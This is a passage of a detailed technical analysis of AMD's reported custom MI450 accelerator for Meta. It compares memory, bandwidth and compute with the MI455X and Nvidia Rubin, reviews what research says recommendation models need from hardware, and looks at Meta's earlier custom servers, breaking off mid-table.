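As of early December, neither company appears to have announced that the custom chip has shipped or that Meta has moved beyond its first Helios systems. AMD's February schedule called for production shipments of the chip by the end of 2026, less than a month away. A delay would not be surprising given the production problems Shan and colleagues described in July, but AMD has not announced one.

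The $1 billion investment adds to the financial ties between the companies but provides no information about the chip's design. AMD sells to Meta, is buying Meta's shares and may eventually give Meta about a tenth of AMD's own shares. AMD therefore has little reason to describe an important customer's chip as a reduced version of its best product, so its silence about the specifications is weak evidence against SemiAnalysis's account.

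### What the statements confirm and leave open

The companies have confirmed that:

- AMD is developing a custom MI450-based GPU for Meta without an additional tape-out.
- AMD planned to use it for Meta's first gigawatt, and Meta has made a binding commitment to buy a gigawatt of AMD accelerators.
- Meta already uses AMD accelerators for training, ranking and recommendation.
- Meta had installed its first Helios systems by late October 2026.

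They have not disclosed:

- the custom chip's compute, memory, link speed, power or price
- the workloads it is meant for
- which chip is in the systems that Meta has installed
- whether Meta can replace custom chips with standard ones in the first gigawatt
- how the warrant converts chips into gigawatts

Zuckerberg's description of the partnership also seems somewhat at odds with SemiAnalysis's description of the chip. In February, he said the agreement would help Meta "deploy efficient inference compute and deliver personal superintelligence". Inference means running a finished model, including a recommendation model that ranks posts, so "efficient inference compute" on its own could describe a recommendation chip. But "personal superintelligence" is Meta's name for the advanced AI it hopes to give each user, so he more likely meant LLMs.

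Zuckerberg may have been talking about all 6 gigawatts, including later AMD products better suited to LLMs. That would resolve the conflict for the agreement as a whole, but AMD had assigned the custom chip to the first gigawatt. If SemiAnalysis is right that the chip runs LLMs poorly, that gigawatt will contribute little to the purpose Zuckerberg emphasized.

His October statement leaves the same uncertainty. Dina quotes him as calling AMD a key partner in building the compute "that's running our frontier models". AMD supplies Meta with CPUs and accelerators, and he did not say which he meant. The remark shows that Meta uses AMD hardware in its most advanced AI work, but not that it will use the custom chip there.

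## What the reported specifications imply for performance

SemiAnalysis's die and stack counts are enough to estimate the custom MI450's performance, assuming its compute dies and memory run as fast as those in the standard MI455X.

### One package

The six reported 24GB stacks hold 144GB. Their bandwidth would be about 11.7 TB/s, half of the 23.3 TB/s that Cozma and colleagues give for the MI455X's twelve stacks. The bandwidth is less certain than the capacity, because a customer that accepts shorter stacks might also accept slower ones. At the memory speed AMD advertised in 2025, the six stacks would deliver 9.8 TB/s.

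The MI450X that AMD launched in November is a reason to prefer the higher estimate. Peddie reports that it has 288GB of memory in eight stacks and the same 23.3 TB/s as the MI455X. Those numbers are hard to reconcile, because with eight stacks each pin would have to carry about 11.4 gigabits per second, more than the 10.7 that Nvidia originally wanted for Rubin. Twelve 8-Hi stacks would also hold 288GB, and each pin would need to carry only 7.6 gigabits per second, as in the MI455X. If AMD builds the MI450X that way, it is already running 8-Hi stacks at full speed, and Meta's chip would have exactly half the MI450X's compute, capacity and bandwidth.

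Four compute dies peak at about 10.1 petaflops with FP8 numbers, or 20.1 petaflops with 4-bit numbers. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*, AMD admitted that the standard chip will fall well short of its peaks in practice. The custom chip uses the same dies, so it will probably fall short by a similar proportion.

The shared cache is probably halved too. According to Cozma and colleagues, each base die has 96MB of shared cache and supplies data to its own four compute dies at up to 27 TB/s. If Meta's package has a single base die, each compute die keeps the same share of cache, and data never has to cross between two halves of the package.

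### Compute, memory and CPU power in proportion

The MI455X can perform about 860 FP8 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory. A program that performs fewer operations per byte is limited by memory bandwidth, which leaves the compute dies idle some of the time. Meta's custom chip has half the compute and half the bandwidth, so its ratio is the same, and a program limited by memory bandwidth on the standard chip will also be limited by it on Meta's.

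According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis claims that the design offers more competitive bandwidth per dollar. Because Meta gets no extra bandwidth per compute die, any such advantage over the standard chip has to come from a lower price. The clearest saving comes from using four fewer layers in each memory stack.

The custom package has two-thirds less memory than the MI455X but only one-third less per petaflop of compute, 14.3GB instead of 21.5GB. This difference matters because Meta could replace each MI455X with two custom packages, which together would match its compute and bandwidth but have 288GB of memory instead of 432GB.

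Ma and colleagues say the goal of the design is a higher CPU ratio. If Meta keeps the standard tray, that ratio would rise from 1.2 to about 2.4 CPU cores per petaflop. Nvidia's standard rack, which the company lists as having 36 CPUs with 88 cores each for 72 accelerators, already has about 2.5. The comparison is rough because the two companies' cores differ, but it suggests that Meta's chip would give AMD's rack about the same ratio as Nvidia's standard rack.

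### Comparison with Nvidia's Rubin

Nvidia has changed Rubin's specifications since SemiAnalysis made its comparison. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reports that Nvidia cut the chip's memory bandwidth from 22 TB/s to 19.2 TB/s and the speed of the links between accelerators from 3.6 TB/s to 3 TB/s, but left memory capacity and compute unchanged. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, describes the change as a quiet edit to the specification sheet. SemiAnalysis had predicted that early shipments would have closer to 20 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

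The memory cut helps AMD's standard chip most. In July, AMD (2026) claimed that a Helios rack had 6% more memory bandwidth than Nvidia's. By November, the claimed advantage had grown to 20%, according to ServerNews' *AMD представила ускорители Instinct MI450X с уменьшенным объёмом памяти* (2026).

The table uses Nvidia's current figures and assumes that Meta's rack also has 72 accelerators.

| | MI455X | Custom MI450 | Nvidia Rubin | Basis for the custom figure |
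|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Per package** | | | | |
| Memory | 432GB | 144GB | 288GB | Reported |
| Memory bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 11.7 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | Derived |
| FP8 compute | 20.1 petaflops | 10.1 petaflops | 17.5 petaflops | Derived |
| **Per petaflop at FP8** | | | | |
| Memory | 21.5GB | 14.3GB | 16.5GB | Derived |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.16 TB/s | 1.16 TB/s | 1.10 TB/s | Derived |
| CPU cores | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | Derived, assuming the standard tray |
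| **Per rack of 72** | | | | |
| Memory | 31.1TB | 10.4TB | 20.7TB | Derived |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,670 TB/s | 840 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s | Derived |
| FP8 compute | 1,450 petaflops | 725 petaflops | 1,260 petaflops | Derived |
| CPUs | 18 | 18 | 36 | Derived, assuming the standard tray |

A rack of custom chips would have half the memory of a Rubin rack, about 60% of its memory bandwidth and 58% of its compute, so Ma and colleagues' claim of a large deficit still holds after Nvidia's cut. The custom chip is close to a half-size Rubin with similar proportions. For each petaflop, it has 13% less memory than Rubin and about 5% more bandwidth.

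The small size matters because the fast scale-up links only connect chips within a rack. Meta would need two racks of custom chips to match the memory of one Rubin rack, and traffic between the two would use the slower scale-out network. In the configuration that Shan and colleagues expect to be most common, that network gives each accelerator 0.2 TB/s in each direction, a ninth of the speed of the standard links inside the rack.

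AMD tested the MI455X itself in October, and the published result gives a rough check on these peak figures. Each accelerator produced 21,333 tokens per second with the LLM DeepSeek-R1. AMD claims this is up to 30% more than Nvidia's published result for Rubin, which implies about 16,400 for Rubin. If the custom chip produced half as much as the MI455X, it would reach about 10,700 tokens per second, or 65% of Rubin's result. It could produce less than that, because it has less memory per unit of compute. Peddie cautions that AMD's figure was a laboratory measurement, not an official benchmark submission, and that it measured total output instead of response time.

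Performance per watt is probably lower too. A July brochure from AMD (2026) lists a maximum power of 2,500 watts for the MI455X, so 72 of them can draw 180 of the rack's roughly 245 kilowatts, leaving about 65 for the CPUs, switches and other equipment. If each custom package drew half as much as an MI455X and the other equipment drew the same, the rack would need about 155 kilowatts to deliver half the compute. A gigawatt of custom racks would then have about a fifth less accelerator compute than a gigawatt of standard ones. The loss would be larger if the package kept all its external links, since those also draw power.

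### Fitting a trillion-parameter LLM

Kimi K2.5, one of the models in NVIDIA's performance projections, has a trillion parameters, or weights. At 4 bits each, they take up 500GB, which requires at least two standard MI455X packages or four custom ones. The two groups have the same total compute and bandwidth, but after loading the weights, the standard pair has 364GB of its 864GB of memory left, while the four custom packages have 76GB of their 576GB left.

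An LLM needs the remaining space for its KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation so the model doesn't have to recompute them. Shan and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 needs about 290MB for 8,192 tokens. In about three months of their own recorded work with AI coding agents, the median request contained 140,000 tokens, which would need about 5GB at DeepSeek-R1's rate. The standard pair could hold 73 requests of that length at once, and the four custom packages could hold 15.

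The fit is tighter in practice because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors that restore the range of the numbers. MXFP4, the format AMD has favored, adds one 8-bit factor for every 32 weights. Nvidia's NVFP4, which the MI455X also supports, adds one for every 16.

| Format | Size of weights | Room in two MI455X packages | Room in four custom packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits, no scaling factors | 500GB | 364GB (73 requests) | 76GB (15 requests) |
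| MXFP4 | 531GB | 333GB (67 requests) | 45GB (9 requests) |
| NVFP4 | 563GB | 302GB (60 requests) | 14GB (2 requests) |

These figures leave no room for the software's other working memory, so in practice an operator using NVFP4 would need more than four custom packages. A model with a less compact cache than DeepSeek-R1's would need even more.

The shortage of memory also limits speed. To produce each token, the accelerators have to read the model's weights and the conversation's cache. Several conversations can share one reading of the weights, so a group of accelerators that holds more conversations produces more tokens per reading. Suppose that each step reads all the weights without scaling factors, that every conversation is 140,000 tokens long, and that memory bandwidth is the only limit. Two MI455X packages could produce about 3,900 tokens per second in total. Four custom packages,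 with the same combined compute and bandwidth, could produce about 1,200, less than a third as many.

But two Rubin packages also have 576GB of memory, so they would be just as short of space. Operators get around this by spreading a model across many more accelerators. Most of the largest LLMs are divided into many sub-networks, called experts, which can sit on different accelerators. Shan and colleagues explain that DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in each set, so moving from 8 accelerators to 64 reduces the number on each from 32 to 4 and frees memory for the cache. They cite an Nvidia result in which this technique raised output per accelerator by up to 2.28 times on a related model.

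Spreading the trillion-parameter model over a full rack would remove most of the custom chip's disadvantage in output. The fair comparison is with 36 MI455X packages, which have the same compute as 72 custom ones:

| | 36 MI455X packages | 72 custom packages |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 15.6TB | 10.4TB |
| Room after 500GB of weights | 15.1TB | 9.9TB |
| Requests of 140,000 tokens held at once | about 3,040 | about 1,990 |
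| Maximum output, if only bandwidth limits it | about 164,000 tokens per second | about 161,000 tokens per second |

The custom group would still hold about a third fewer conversations. That is a drawback for AI agents, which resend much of the same text with each request. In Shan and colleagues' recordings, an unlimited cache could have supplied 99.2% of the input in the median case. A group with less memory has to discard and recompute more of its stored results, or move more of them to slower CPU memory.

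Larger models would also use up the extra room. NVIDIA bases its training projections on a model with 10 trillion parameters, whose weights would occupy 5TB at 4 bits. They would fill almost half the memory of a custom rack, about a quarter of a Rubin rack's, and about a sixth of a standard Helios rack's.

The near-equal output in the table also depends on the assumptions that communication between packages adds no overhead and that AMD's software can spread the model efficiently across them. Shan and colleagues found that the software could not yet do this on Helios in July.

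### The cost of splitting a model

When a model's experts are on different packages, the accelerators have to send each token's data to the packages that hold its experts and collect the results. If the experts are spread evenly over two packages, about half of this data has to cross the network. With four packages the share is three-quarters, so the total data crossing the network rises by 50%.

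Whether this slows the model down depends on the speed of the links. Four custom packages have twice as many links as two MI455X packages. If every link keeps its standard speed, the transfers would take about 25% less time, despite the extra data. If each package had only the 0.53 TB/s of link bandwidth implied by the lower of the two network estimates below, the transfers would take about 2.5 times as long.

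In the rack-scale comparison, almost all the data has to leave its package in both groups, so the number of packages makes little difference to the total amount transferred. Compared with the other group, the custom group would need about half as much time for transfers at the standard link speed, or about 1.7 times as much at the lower speed. These estimates ignore the fixed delay of each transfer, which faster links do not remove.

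### The conflicting network descriptions

The link speed is unclear from SemiAnalysis's two articles. Ma and colleagues assumed it was unchanged, while Shan and colleagues described Meta's rack as having six switches of 51.2 terabits per second instead of the usual twelve of 102.4.

In the standard rack, the accelerators limit network bandwidth. Each MI455X has 72 lanes of 200 gigabits per second, six to each switch, for a total of 14.4 terabits (1.8 terabytes) per second in each direction. Each switch uses only 432 of its 512 lanes.

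If Meta's six switches replace those twelve, their combined capacity is 307 terabits per second, or at most 4.3 terabits (0.53 terabytes) per second for each of the 72 accelerators. The usable speed could be 0.45 terabytes per second if each accelerator connects to every switch through whole 200-gigabit lanes, because it can then have only three lanes per switch.

| Scale-up network | One-way speed per accelerator | One-way speed per petaflop at FP8 |
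|---|---|---|
| Standard MI455X rack | 1.8 TB/s | 0.09 TB/s |
| Custom MI450, standard links | 1.8 TB/s | 0.18 TB/s |
| Custom MI450, six smaller switches | up to 0.53 TB/s | up to 0.05 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1.5 TB/s | 0.09 TB/s |

With the standard links, Meta's chip would have twice as much network speed per unit of compute as either rival, but with six smaller switches it would have about 40% less than either.

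The context of Shan and colleagues' sentence suggests that the network is the slower one. The sentence directly follows their description of the scale-up switches, and the standard rack has six switch trays, which matches the number of switches in Meta's. Ma and colleagues may have counted trays when they wrote that the number of switches was the same, so their observation could be correct even with slower links.

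Other details suggest that the six switches belong to the scale-out network instead. Shan and colleagues call them Minipack, the name of a line of switches that Meta developed for its data-center network. The switches also have enough capacity for a rack with 1.6 terabits per second of scale-out bandwidth per accelerator. Such a rack needs about 115 terabits per second toward the accelerators and the same toward the rest of the data center, for a total of 230 out of the 307 available.

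Shan and colleagues also report that about 85% of the scale-up links in Meta's deployment need retimers, chips that restore a weakened signal. Their figure for Helios in general is up to 85%, which suggests that Meta's rack uses much the same cabling at the same speed. Overall, the standard scale-up links seem somewhat more likely, but there is too little evidence to rely on this.

Whether the chip is as "terrible" for LLMs as SemiAnalysis says depends on its network and software. With standard links and mature software, Meta could run many LLMs reasonably well by spreading them across a rack, although it would need nearly twice as many packages as with Rubin. With the slower network, spreading a model across packages would slow it down much more, and SemiAnalysis's description would be more accurate.

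## What studies of recommendation models show about their hardware needs

The case for the custom MI450 depends on recommendation models needing a lot of CPU capacity but less accelerator memory than LLMs. Published research, most of it by Meta's engineers, somewhat supports the CPU argument but is less favorable to cutting memory. Many of Meta's models would fit in the custom chip's smaller memory, but its engineers have found good uses for extra memory when they had it.

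### From an ad request to a score

When someone opens Instagram, Meta's software picks out a list of ads that might suit them, and a recommendation model scores each one. Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems*, published the design that became standard at Facebook, known as DLRM. It scores an ad in four steps:

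1. The model looks up each category that describes the user or the ad, such as an ID or a language, in an embedding table. The matching row is a list of numbers that the model learned in training.
2. A small neural network turns the numerical inputs, such as how often people have clicked on the ad, into a list of the same length.
3. The model compares every pair of lists by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results.
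4. A second neural network turns these comparisons into a probability, such as the chance of a click.

The two neural networks, which engineers call the dense layers, take up little memory but need a lot of arithmetic. The embedding tables take up a lot of memory and need little arithmetic. A row of 64 numbers at four bytes each is 256 bytes, and the rows for a given user, ad and city sit at unrelated places in tables that can run to many gigabytes. Adding up the rows takes about one operation for every four bytes read, whereas the MI455X can perform hundreds of operations per byte, so the speed of a lookup depends almost entirely on the memory.

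Naumov and colleagues timed a small model with eight tables, each with a million rows of 64 numbers. It processed about two million randomly generated examples in 256 seconds on one Intel server CPU and in 62 seconds on one Nvidia V100 accelerator. The dense layers took a large share of the time on the CPU but almost none on the accelerator, where table lookups took much of the time. The tables took up only 2GB, so the test did not measure what happens when a model doesn't fit in memory.

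More recent timings, from AMD's previous-generation MI350X, show how much bandwidth lookups can use. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Meta and AMD, describes one test in which 65,536 examples each needed 55 rows from each of five tables. At 384 bytes per row, the chip read about 6.9GB in 1.48 milliseconds, which implies a rate of 4.7 TB/s, or nearly 60% of its peak memory bandwidth. When the requests were concentrated on popular rows, the time fell to 0.78 milliseconds. This implies 8.9 TB/s, more than the memory can supply, so some rows must have come from the cache.

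These results suggest that it makes sense for a recommendation team to want high memory bandwidth per dollar. They provide less evidence about capacity needs, which depend on the size of the embedding tables.

### How large the tables get

Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, give an example of a table with 10 billion rows of 512 numbers each. During training, the standard Adam method stores two extra numbers for each number in the table, which it uses to decide how much to change that number at each step. With 32-bit numbers throughout, the table and these extra numbers take up about 60TB.

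Zhai and colleagues used less accelerator memory by switching to a more compact version of Adam and storing its extra numbers in the CPU's memory. This left two bytes per number on the accelerators. The table below shows how many packages their example would fill, not counting anything else the model needs.

| Data in accelerator memory | Total size | Custom MI450 packages | MI455X packages |
|---|---|---|---|
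| 32-bit table with Adam's extra numbers | 61.4TB | 427 | 143 |
| 32-bit table only | 20.5TB | 143 | 48 |
| Two bytes per number | 10.2TB | 72 | 24 |

Even the most compact version would leave almost no memory for the rest of the model on a full rack of 72 custom chips. A group of 36 MI455X packages, with the same compute, would have more than 5TB left.

Engineers split large tables across accelerators. For the whole batch of examples, each accelerator looks up the rows it holds, and then all of them exchange results. As with LLMs, the total memory of the group therefore matters more than the memory of one chip. The exchange also makes recommendation models depend on the speed of the links between accelerators, which is unclear for Meta's version of Helios.

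### The work that falls to CPUs

CPUs use ordinary server memory, which is slower than HBM but much cheaper per gigabyte. Recommendation systems use it for tables that do not fit on the accelerators and for data such as the extra numbers the Adam optimizer stores. The standard Helios tray has 1TB of server memory and four accelerators with 1,728GB of HBM in total. If Meta keeps that tray, its four custom chips would have 576GB, so there would be three times as much server memory per gigabyte of HBM.

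AMD writes in a technical blog post that recommendation models put a higher load than LLMs on the connection between CPU and accelerator. In *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, Ding, Course and colleagues at Meta (2026) found that moving embedding rows from the CPU's memory to the accelerator could take up most of the transfer time when a model reads long user histories. When they reduced the rows from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers on one server with Nvidia H100 accelerators, lookup time fell from 13 to 7.9 milliseconds. The server could also handle 4,400 requests per second within an 80-millisecond limit, up from 3,600.

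That result is good evidence that the CPU side can hold back a recommendation system, but weaker evidence that more CPU cores would help, because Ding and colleagues changed the amount of data and not the processors. A faster connection might have helped just as much. The researchers also solved part of the problem in software, which costs less than a custom chip.

CPUs also prepare data for training, but not always in the same server as the accelerators. In an August post about its GEM ads model, Meta (2026) described "distributed readers" that assemble training examples and sort them by length so that each accelerator gets a similar amount of work. If the readers run on separate servers, Meta can add more without changing the tray.

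Zhang and colleagues give a more direct reason to doubt that CPU memory is a good substitute for HBM. They trained a model that ranks Facebook-style feeds, and training ran more than 10% faster when they moved its embedding tables from CPU memory into HBM and changed how they divided the tables. The MI350X's larger memory made the move possible. Engineers often settle for keeping tables in CPU memory because the accelerator is full, and the custom chip would fill up sooner than the MI350X.

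### Training results on the MI350X

The paper by Zhang and colleagues is the closest published evidence on how AMD's accelerators handle Meta's recommendation work. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) describes AMD's own June benchmark entries, which covered two language models and an image generator but no recommendation model.

Zhang and colleagues trained ten of Meta's production models on the MI350X and on Nvidia's B200, using the same number of accelerators and the same batch sizes (the number of examples an accelerator processes at once). The MI350X was 1.2% faster on average, but results for individual models ranged from 18% slower to 30% faster. The two chips have nearly the same peak compute and the same memory bandwidth, but the MI350X has 288GB of memory and the B200 has 180GB.

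The paper lists each model's total number of parameters, which can be used to estimate how much of the custom chip's memory they would fill. The last two columns assume four bytes per parameter, with the parameters split evenly across the same number of accelerators. They exclude the extra values the optimizer stores and all working memory.

| Model | Accelerators | Parameters | MI350X speed relative to B200 | Parameters per accelerator | Share of 144GB |
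|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.1 billion | 82% | under 0.1GB | under 1% |
| B | 8 | 100 billion | 114% | 50GB | 35% |
| C | 64 | 200 billion | 121% | 13GB | 9% |
| D | 64 | 300 billion | 98% | 19GB | 13% |
| E | 64 | 300 billion | 94% | 19GB | 13% |
| F | 128 | 3.6 trillion | 92% | 113GB | 78% |
| G | 64 | 30 billion | 92% | 2GB | 1% |
| H | 64 | 500 billion | 96% | 31GB | 22% |
| I | 80 | 1.9 trillion | 102% | 95GB | 66% |
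| J | 24 | 20 billion | 130% | 3GB | 2% |

The parameters of eight of the ten models would take up about a third of the custom chip's memory or less. Models F and I would be much harder to fit, and their engineers might have to store parameters in fewer bits, add accelerators or keep some tables in the CPU's memory.

The jobs are also small compared with LLM training. Three-quarters of Meta's production recommendation jobs use 64 accelerators or fewer, and 99% use 128 or fewer. Most would fit in one rack, so they would rarely need the slower network between racks. These small job sizes and the near-tie between the 180GB and 288GB chips are the best published support for giving recommendation work a smaller accelerator.

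But Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the batch sizes equal, which left some of the MI350X's memory unused. When they let it process larger batches, three of the models sped up:

- Model D went from 98% to 102% of the B200's speed.
- Model E went from 94% to 110%.
- Model F went from 92% to 95%.

For these models, the extra memory brought gains of 3% to 17%. Zhang and colleagues also report other gains from it. A model that recommends friends trained 26% faster with twice the batch size and 51% faster with six times the batch size. For another model, which ranks social content, doubling the batch size made the MI350X 12% to 15% faster than the B200, which ran out of memory at the doubled size.

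The extra memory can also reduce computation. During training, an accelerator stores a model's intermediate results, called activations, until it uses them to adjust the model's parameters. If they don't all fit in memory, it discards some and recomputes them later. In a test with a small language model, the MI350X kept all of them and processed 96.4 examples per second, while the B200 had to recompute many and processed 71.5. A recommendation model might not show the same difference, but Zhang and colleagues also used recomputation on recommendation models. For one feed-ranking model, larger batches, less recomputation and better placement of the tables together raised training speed by 26%.

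More memory can also improve the predictions. Zhang and colleagues reduced a feed-ranking model's prediction error by 0.11% by increasing its attention layers from 8 to 20. They say an improvement of about this size usually takes months of work on a mature model. The larger model fit on the MI350X but would have needed more accelerators with the B200.

These memory needs are a problem for the custom chip, because its 144GB is half the memory of the MI350X and a fifth less than that of the B200. Its estimated bandwidth is about 46% higher than either chip's, so Meta could use fewer packages for work that depends on bandwidth, but that would make the memory shortage worse. Matching the bandwidth of 64 MI350X accelerators would take about 44 custom packages, which would have 6.3TB of memory in total instead of 18.4TB.

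Meta ran the B200 at 750 watts and the MI350X at 1,000, and the two chips use different software, so their near-tie does not isolate the effect of memory. The paper also presents large memory as AMD's main advantage, and some of its writers work for AMD and have an interest in that conclusion. Still, the gains from larger batches come from changing the settings on one chip, and they would probably persist on the next generation.

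Meta can also adapt its models to smaller memory. Zhang and colleagues mention cutting activation memory by about 25% on an older in-house chip, which made room for much larger embedding tables. Many models could probably work within the custom MI450's limits, though adapting them would take engineering time and sacrifice some speed.

### Models that read a user's history

The older DLRM design depends heavily on features that engineers choose by hand. Newer models instead learn patterns directly from a long record of what each user has watched, liked or skipped. They do this with attention, the method LLMs use to relate each word in a text to the others.

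Meta's interest in more demanding models began earlier, with short videos. According to Converge Digest's *AI Infrastructure Summit*, Yee Jiun Song, a Meta vice president of engineering, said that recommending videos from strangers required much more understanding of the content than ranking posts from friends. The video models needed orders of magnitude more computation than CPUs could provide, so Meta turned to accelerators.

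In 2024, Zhai and colleagues introduced a sequence-based design called HSTU. The largest version had 1.5 trillion parameters, while the older models stopped improving in quality at about 200 billion. One HSTU model needed 285 times as much computation as the DLRM it replaced. It still handled 1.5 to 3 times as many requests with the same inference resources, because it shared most of the work among the candidates for a user. In a live test, the model improved the main engagement measure by 12.4%.

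The approach has since spread beyond Meta. MLCommons, the industry group that runs the MLPerf benchmarks, built its newest recommendation test around HSTU to reflect the computing patterns of modern systems. A chip that Meta chose for the DLRMs of 2019 would therefore suit a shrinking part of the work.

Ding and colleagues show how quickly hardware demands can grow and how much a better design can limit that growth. Their successor to HSTU, ULTRA-HSTU, processes only part of a user's history in detail at a time, and some of its layers process only recent events. The figures below are for scoring one example.

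| Model | Events in the history | Layers | Trillion operations per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSTU | 3,072 | 6 | 0.118 |
| HSTU | 16,384 | 10 | 4.692 |
| ULTRA-HSTU | 16,384 | 18 | 0.436 |

Extending the original design to a longer history multiplied its computation by 40. The new design has more layers but used about a tenth as much computation for the same history, which was still nearly four times what the original used for the shorter one. Meta has deployed the new design on a video service with billions of users, where it increased viewing measures by about 4%.

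With histories of about 3,000 events and batches of 256, Ding and colleagues also cut the training memory for each layer from 7GB to 2.3GB. At those rates, 18 layers would need 126GB before the change, nearly filling the custom chip's 144GB, and 41GB after it, leaving about 100GB for tables and everything else. Zhai and colleagues had already identified activations as a major obstacle to scaling these models, because recommendation systems train with large batches.

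Longer histories also increase the traffic from the CPU. If each of 16,384 events needs a row of 512 numbers, one user's history takes up about 4.2MB even at four bits per number. At 4,400 requests per second, that would be roughly 18GB per second. This traffic is one reason the newer models strengthen the case for a better CPU side, though again more for its memory and connections than for its cores.

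Sequence-based recommenders have layers similar to those of LLMs, but they run differently. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) notes that HSTU is not autoregressive, meaning it does not generate its output one token at a time. Unlike an LLM, it can process a user's history and score many candidates in one pass. The custom chip's difficulty with long LLM conversations therefore does not directly apply to recommendation, even when the models are equally large.

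### GEM and the Adaptive Ranking Model

The difference in hardware needs is smallest for Meta's largest ads models. GEM, the foundation model behind ad recommendations on Facebook and Instagram, has trillions of embedding parameters and billions of parameters in its dense layers. Meta trains it on several thousand accelerators, far more than the typical recommendation job uses, and increased the total training computation fourfold in 12 months.

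GEM used only 20% to 25% of the accelerators' peak compute, even after Meta had doubled its efficiency. This is partly due to a shortage of memory. Meta says long user histories push memory toward its limit and force the accelerators to recompute activations. It also lists communication delays and uneven amounts of work as causes. A chip with fewer compute dies but the same memory might suit such a model well, but the custom MI450 reportedly gives up more memory than compute.

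According to Meta, its engineers avoided exchanging data among thousands of accelerators at once by dividing them into smaller groups of, for example, 256, each with a full copy of GEM's tables. But the copies took up a lot of HBM. If the tables had 3 trillion parameters at four bytes each, every accelerator would hold about 47GB of its group's copy, which is about a third of the custom chip's memory and a ninth of the MI455X's.

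Meta then removed most of this overhead by splitting the copies further and reassembling the parts when needed over the fast links inside each server. It also stores some activations in fewer bits and selects which ones to recompute. These methods would also help on the custom chip, but less so if its scale-up links are slower than standard.

The models that select ads in real time are growing in the same way. In a March post about its Adaptive Ranking Model, Meta (2026) said it was serving models with about a trillion parameters by spreading each one over several accelerators, with response times of around a tenth of a second. At one byte per parameter, such a model would need seven custom packages or three standard MI455X packages. Three standard packages have as much compute as six custom ones, so Meta would need only one custom package's worth of extra compute to get enough memory. At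 two bytes, it would need 14 custom packages or five standard ones, and the custom group would have 40% more compute.

Meta will not stop using smaller models soon. In an April post about its software for tuning accelerators, Meta (2026) wrote that it runs very different families of recommendation models at the same time, and that a single ads request can pass through several of them. Meta could use the custom chips for the smaller models and other chips for GEM. The design would then be reasonable for part of the recommendation fleet, but it would be harder to justify if most of Meta's orders for this AMD generation are for the custom version, as SemiAnalysis reports.

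### The tests that would settle the question

No published study appears to measure the custom MI450. SemiAnalysis says the benefit Meta's teams wanted was more CPU power, but none of the research above varies the number of CPU cores per accelerator while keeping the accelerators the same. Without such a test, it is impossible to tell how much doubling that ratio would speed up recommendation.

Meta could test the design on hardware it already has by limiting its MI350X accelerators to 144GB and measuring how much slower the ten production models train. It could also switch off half the CPU cores in a server and measure the slowdown. If training slowed sharply with fewer cores but only slightly with less memory, the custom design would look sensible. Meta's engineers may have run similar tests before they chose the chip, but they have not published any results.

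## How Meta's earlier custom servers and chips turned out

Meta has adapted hardware to its recommendation models before. SemiAnalysis cites two examples, an Nvidia server called Grand Teton and an Nvidia rack system called Ariel, as warnings about the custom MI450. Meta's in-house MTIA chips are a more encouraging precedent, but they do similar work to the custom MI450, so it is unclear why Meta would pay AMD for one.

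### Grand Teton and its extra storage

Grand Teton holds eight accelerators in one chassis. In its October announcement, Meta (2022) said the server would suit both recommendation models and work that depends more on compute, such as analyzing the content of posts. Grand Teton moved data between CPUs and accelerators four times as fast as the earlier Zion platform. Zion needed three boxes connected by cables, so the single chassis was easier to install and had fewer parts that could fail.

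Meta's server for Nvidia's H100 differed from the standard one mainly in having an extra tray. According to Ma and colleagues, the tray held four Broadcom switches, 16 solid-state drives and eight network cards. The switches let more devices share the CPUs' limited number of connections, called PCIe lanes. Meta's infrastructure teams wanted the drives for checkpoints, saved copies of a model that let training resume after a failure. The teams training the models used the drives much less than expected, and Meta eventually canceled the design.

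Meta's description of its training clusters fits that account. In a March 2024 post about two clusters, each with 24,576 H100s in Grand Teton servers, Meta (2024) said checkpoints went to Tectonic, its networked storage system, which keeps data on separate servers. The post does not mention the drives inside Grand Teton.

The amount of storage the tray added is less clear. The independent notes *meta's h100 clusters* list two drives for each switch, or eight per server, half of SemiAnalysis's number. Ma and colleagues also argue that Meta could have connected eight drives without the Broadcom switches, because Nvidia's network cards could do the switching, but their lane count doesn't add up. The eight main network cards need 128 lanes, two others need 16, management needs four and the drives need 32, for a total of 180. Two CPUs with 80 lanes each provide only 160, which leaves enough for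 three drives at four lanes each. The tray may therefore have been more useful than SemiAnalysis suggests.

Ma and colleagues report two other reasons for the tray, easier repairs and freedom to use network cards from Nvidia's competitors, but reject both. Technicians could not service the switches, and Meta's networking software still depended on Nvidia's version of the protocol that carries data between accelerators. The wider platform did give Meta some flexibility. In October 2024, Meta (2024) announced a version of Grand Teton for AMD's MI300X accelerator.

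ServeTheHome's *This is the Meta Grand Teton 8x NVIDIA H100 AI Machine* described the server as very similar to other manufacturers' H100 servers, and noted its storage array and at least ten network cards.

Local storage has since become more useful to Meta. In July 2026, Meta described using spare memory and flash drives in its accelerator servers to cache training data, which reduces the time accelerators spend waiting (Meta, 2026). Meta did not say in the post whether any of these are Grand Teton servers.

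### Ariel, with twice as many CPUs

For the next generation, Meta modified Nvidia's GB200, which joins 72 accelerators in one scale-up network. The standard board has one Grace CPU and two accelerators, while Meta's version, Ariel, has one of each. The complete system, which Meta calls Catalina, therefore needs twice as many boards and fills two racks of 36 accelerators each, connected by cables.

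Arnold and Bowman (2025), in *Meta’s Catalina Platform (NVL72)*, a presentation by two Meta employees, compared the two systems:

| For 72 accelerators | Standard GB200 | Meta's Catalina |
|---|---|---|
| CPUs | 36 | 72 |
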